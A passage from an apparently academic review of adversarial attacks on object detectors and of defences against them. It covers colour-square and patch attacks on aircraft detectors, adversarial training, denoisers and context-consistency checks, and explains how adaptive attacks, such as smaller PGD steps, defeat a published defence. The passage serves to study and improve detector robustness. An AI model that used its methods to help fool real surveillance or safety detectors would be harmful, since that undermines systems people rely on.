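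Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested guidance of this kind in *ColorFD*, an attack on detectors of aircraft in aerial photographs. The attack places a few small squares of plain colour on each aircraft and searches for positions and colours that make the detector miss it. This evolutionary search maintains a population of candidate solutions, combines them and keeps the better ones. In the guided version, the attack first covers different parts of an aircraft and records how much the detector's confidence changes. It then confines the search to the parts where confidence changed most, called key regions. This is a fixed map, because the attack sets the regions before it optimises the squares.

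A second version averages the key regions of many aircraft of the same type into one map, so it doesn't have to probe each new aircraft. The table shows the share of aircraft that each detector missed after the attack:

| Aircraft and search | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 407, unguided | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
| All 407, key regions | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |
| 306 twin-engine jets, unguided | 72.2% | 71.6% | 97.4% |
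| 306 twin-engine jets, key regions | 78.1% | 80.4% | 87.9% |
| 306 twin-engine jets, averaged map | 77.1% | 75.2% | 99.3% |

Restricting the search to key regions raised the success rate by 7 to 9 points on the two YOLO detectors but lowered it by 7 on Faster R-CNN. Guo and colleagues suggest that Faster R-CNN's final scores are a poor guide because they don't show what happens in its region-proposal stage. Their control with random noise supports this. Faster R-CNN missed 11.3% of aircraft when the noise could fall anywhere on them, 5.4% when it was confined to the key regions, and 3.9% on clean images. The probing had apparently picked parts of the aircraft that mattered less than average. The unguided search also succeeded so often on Faster R-CNN that restricting it could improve little and could easily exclude good solutions.

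The comparison doesn't show whether guidance helps an attacker with a fixed number of queries. Both searches ran for the same number of rounds, but the guided search first used many extra queries to find key regions. The unguided search might have done as well if it had used that many extra queries on more rounds. The averaged map needs far fewer queries per image and still beats the unguided search on all three detectors. However, Guo and colleagues built the map from 306 jets, and the success rates for the jets correspond to whole numbers out of 306. They apparently tested the map on the same jets, so its advantage could be smaller on new ones.

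Guidance also contributes less to the attack's strength than its other parts do. Even without guidance, ColorFD beat Bbox-Att, an earlier evolutionary patch attack, by 28 points on both YOLO detectors and by 45 points on Faster R-CNN.

One of those other parts deals with several aircraft in the same image. ColorFD adds up the detector's highest remaining confidence for each aircraft and tries to lower the total. If a new candidate does better on one aircraft and worse on the rest, ColorFD copies only the squares for the aircraft that improved, provided the total doesn't rise. AFOG's summed loss has no such safeguard. Guo and colleagues don't report ColorFD's results without this selective copying, so its contribution is unclear.

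### Physical tests

AFOG's perturbation would be nearly impossible to reproduce in a real scene. It changes almost every pixel by a few brightness levels, so an attacker would have to tint the sky, the road and every object in exact alignment with the camera's sensor. Physical attacks instead use visible patterns that cover part of an object and must work despite changes in light, distance and angle.

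Guo and colleagues tried ColorFD on four model aircraft, using YOLOv5u and a fixed camera. The detector missed all four, although the printed colours and positions differed slightly from the computed ones. Four successes are weak evidence of reliability, because an attack that worked only half the time would still succeed four times in a row in one of every sixteen such tests. Guo and colleagues also warn that a change in viewpoint, scale or camera position can weaken the attack. They did not repeat the physical test without guidance or on a detection transformer.

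Small tests like this are common because physical experiments take a lot of work and their conditions are hard to repeat. *PADetBench* (2024) instead uses realistic simulations to test every attack on the same scenes and viewpoints. It covers 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors. Simulation can make a comparison fair, but the ranking still needs to be checked in physical tests.

Detection transformers have sometimes looked safer in such comparisons. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) found that a DETR-type detector was the most resistant to all the attacks tested. Patches that target self-attention have since reduced the detection performance of other detection transformers to near zero, so resistance to a general-purpose patch is weak evidence of resistance to one made for the architecture.

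### Adversarial training and robust backbones

Adversarial training, the most established defence, attacks the detector during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. With the earlier notation, training looks for parameters that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, usually a few steps of PGD, and the outer part is ordinary training on the attacked images.

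Earlier work started from a backbone trained on clean images and used attacked images only when training the detector. Li, Chen and Hu argue that detection datasets are too small for this. They start from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, a much larger classification dataset. They then train the whole detector on attacked images, but update the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate to preserve its robustness. To save time, they use each gradient to update both the detector and the attack.

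They tested three detectors on COCO, including the detection transformer DN-DETR. The attack raised the classification loss for 20 steps, with a limit of 4 brightness levels. Each cell gives the mAP at an IoU of 0.5, first on clean and then on attacked images:

| Detector | Standard training | Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | Adversarial training, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
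| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

The robust backbone helped on both clean and attacked images. DN-DETR still lost about 13 points on clean images compared with standard training, and the attack removed almost half of its remaining score. Switching to a ConvNeXt backbone raised DN-DETR's scores to 52.0 on clean images and 32.0 under attack. The three designs scored within 2.5 points of one another under attack, so a detection transformer seems about as hard to protect as a convolutional detector.

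The protection is weaker for small objects, which matters in crowded scenes. Attacks cut the robust DN-DETR's score on COCO's main measure from 49.6 to 26.7 for large objects and from 12.5 to 5.3 for small ones. Li, Chen and Hu found that most errors under attack were missed objects and background mistaken for objects.

AFOG and the self-attention attack would probably lower accuracy more than these scores suggest. Both normally use a limit of 8 levels, twice the limit behind these scores. They also have different objectives from the attacks in Li, Chen and Hu's training, which used the detector's usual loss. Training against several objectives may help. In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, training on a mix of strong attacks with different goals gave better protection than training on any single attack.

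A different approach limits how much a detector's output can change for a given change in the image. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) does this by constraining the Lipschitz constant of a single-shot detector during its design and training. A small enough constant protects against any small change to the image, whatever the attack method. Applying this to DETR would require a firm bound on the inputs to its self-attention, or a different form of self-attention.

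### Denoising

A denoiser is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the detector, so the detector doesn't need retraining. Song and colleagues used a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained it on clean vehicle images, hoping the reconstruction would drop anything unusual.

In Song and colleagues' test, denoising with the autoencoder recovered only about 5% of the mAP that YOLOv5 had lost to their artificial noise, raising it from 16.4 to 17.0. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the score rose from 27.8 to 30.8, but at the stricter threshold of 0.75 it fell from 16.8 to 16.0. They attribute the fall to fine detail lost in reconstruction, which makes it harder to place boxes precisely. They did not test gradient-based attacks, which could be harder to remove because an attacker who knows about the autoencoder can compute a perturbation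 that survives it.

### Checking whether the objects fit together

When a scene contains several objects, a defence can check whether they fit together, which isn't possible with a classifier. A boat in a row of parked cars is suspicious, even if the detector is confident about it. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) use this idea in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes*. They divide the image into a three-by-three grid and turn each detection into a word that combines its class and its cell. The words for one image form a sentence. They then hide one word at a time, and a language model trained on such sentences from annotated images estimates how well the hidden word fits the others. They use the lowest estimate as the image's score and flag the image as a possible attack if the score is low.

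Yin and colleagues measure the check by its AUC, the probability that an attacked image looks less consistent than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On COCO, the AUC was 0.84 to 0.88 for attacks that changed an object's label or invented an object, but only 0.55 for attacks that hid one. On the less crowded VOC images, the AUC for hidden objects was 0.74. Yin and colleagues explain that removing one object from a crowded scene hardly affects how well the rest fit together. Having many objects therefore makes a hidden object harder to detect, although it makes a wrong label easier to detect.

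Vanishing attacks expose a more basic problem. The published algorithm starts with a score of 1 and lowers it for each detected object that doesn't fit, so if an attack removes every detection, the image keeps the highest possible score. An operator could treat empty scenes as suspicious, but this would also flag roads that really are empty.

The check also misses false labels that suit the scene, such as a bus relabelled as a car. The tested attacks were not designed to exploit this, although CAA, one of the attacks in Winter's benchmark, already uses labels that fit their surroundings. Yin and colleagues suggest combining the check with others. One candidate is feature squeezing, which reduces an image's colour depth, smooths it and checks whether the output changes. For objects hidden from Faster R-CNN on COCO, it reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for the context check.

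### What an adaptive test would require

Neither Yahn and colleagues nor Jayasundara and colleagues report testing their attack on a defended detector. Jayasundara and colleagues leave to future work defences that make the encoder's attention more robust. Running either attack unchanged on a defended detector wouldn't be an adequate test, because a defence can look strong just by disrupting an attack that wasn't designed to account for it.

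Li, Chen and Hu defeated AARD, a defence for the detector SSD that trains an extra network to tell attacked images from clean ones, by using smaller attack steps. AARD's inventors had reported a score of 41.5 on attacked VOC images. Li, Chen and Hu used the released code and model, kept the limit on pixel changes at 8 brightness levels and reduced the PGD step from 8 levels to 2. The score fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an SSD with no defence. The extra network recognised attacks that used large steps but missed those that used a series of small ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that adaptive attacks can also substantially bypass defences against patches.

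In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against the whole system. For Song's denoiser, this means computing gradients through the autoencoder and the detector together. Some defences round pixel values, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If a defence changes the image at random, the attacker needs to average gradients over several random changes. Against a context check, an attack succeeds only if it fools the detector and also passes the check. The experimenter should also retune the step size for each defence and confirm that the attack gets stronger with more steps and a higher perturbation limit. If it doesn't, the optimisation has probably failed, and the score is little evidence of how well the defence works.

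A defended detector would also be useful for measuring what AFOG's map adds. Li, Chen and Hu's robust DN-DETR still scored 16.8 on COCO's main measure under their attack, which leaves more room to see a difference than the near-zero scores of most undefended detectors. The experiment would run AFOG with and without its map under the same limit, and include the vanishing and self-attention attacks for comparison.

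Guided attacks can also be used to train detectors. *PBCAT* (2025) describes adversarial training that uses gradients to choose where to place small patches and combines them with a faint perturbation over the whole image. This training is meant to protect against many kinds of physical patterns, including ones absent from the training data. Under one attack that covers a surface with an adversarial texture, PBCAT improved detection accuracy by 29.7% over earlier defences. PBCAT uses gradients to place patches, whereas AFOG uses them to adjust a weight for every pixel, so this result doesn't show that training on AFOG's images would work equally well.

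Such training would take a lot of computation with AFOG's usual ten steps, since each training image would need ten extra passes through the detector. Li, Chen and Hu's method of using each gradient twice could reduce the computation, and the same gradient could also update the map. An experimenter could test whether the map is worth including by training one detector on AFOG's images and another on images from the same attack without the map, then testing both against attacks not used in training.
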